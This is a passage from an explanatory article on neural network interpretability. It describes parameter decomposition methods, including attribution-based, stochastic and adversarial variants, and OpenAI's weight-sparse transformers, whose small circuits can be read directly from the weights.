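On the input (3, 0), the first component outputs (3, 3) and the second outputs (0, 0), so we can remove the second without changing the result. On the input (0, 2), we can remove the first. We could also split W by rows, into [1 1; 0 0] + [0 0; 1 −1], which also add up to W. But on the input (3, 0), both row components have nonzero outputs, so we can't remove either without changing the result. If inputs usually contain only one of the two features, the method will split W by columns.

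Researchers at Apollo Research introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. Lee Sharkey, one of its developers, describes it as a kind of "model unmerging" on Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*. APD treats the network as a sum of many smaller networks and tries to recover them. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes, keeps only the largest contributors, and trains the components so that these few reproduce the model's output. Each component has as many parameters as the whole network, so the method was practical only for toy models. It was also sensitive to its settings.

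The stochastic version uses much smaller pieces, each a matrix that reads one direction and writes one direction, like the columns above. A small extra network predicts how important each piece is on the current input, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1, and penalizes changes in the model's output, so less important pieces can shrink more. The method recovered known mechanisms in toy models better than APD did, and it worked on somewhat larger networks.

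In 2026, Goodfire applied a third version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a small language model. It looks for the removals that do the most damage instead of relying on random ones. Suppose 100 pieces judged unimportant each affect a logit, half of them by +1 and half by −1. Their effects cancel, so removing all of them leaves the logit unchanged, and an ordinary sufficiency test would give a perfect score. Scaling them at random typically shifts the logit by about 3. But an adversary who removes only the negative ones shifts it by 50, which shows that the pieces matter.

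Goodfire's team found that adversarial removal was important for identifying which components caused an output, and thinks this casts some doubt on circuits found with less demanding tests. Adversarial removal tests causal sufficiency more strictly than any of the SAE or neuron studies did. Goodfire's method also splits up attention layers, which SAEs and transcoders have always handled badly, and the team built attribution graphs from the components.

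In principle, weight components are the best units for studying composition, because they are parts of the model's computation rather than of the activations it produces. But they are harder to evaluate than neurons. Researchers have to train the components, so their number and boundaries may depend on the training settings, and nobody knows the true components of a language model. Two mechanisms that are active on nearly every token are also hard to separate, because few inputs require only one of them. The evidence so far comes from a small model, whereas Goodfire has tested neurons in a model with 35 billion parameters.

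### Training a model to have small circuits

The remaining option is to build a model that is easier to decompose. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), OpenAI researchers trained small transformers with almost all weights fixed at zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which leaves much less room for interference.

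They tested the models on 20 simple Python tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still do it well with all other units fixed at their average values. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

The circuit for matching quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. One neuron in the first layer fires on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, so the model predicts the matching mark. Researchers can read every step from the weights, including the reason the head attends to the opening mark, which attribution graphs leave out.

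Sparse models' circuits are the clearest in this literature by the standards of composition and sufficiency. But a sparse model needs about 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary model of the same ability, which makes training a frontier model this way impractical. It was also hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a readable small model doesn't explain a large one that already exists.

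The OpenAI team has tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps that translate activations between them at each layer. A researcher could then change a readable unit in the sparse model and map the change onto the ordinary one. Early results were promising, but the maps are approximations, so they reintroduce the reconstruction error that made SAEs hard to trust.
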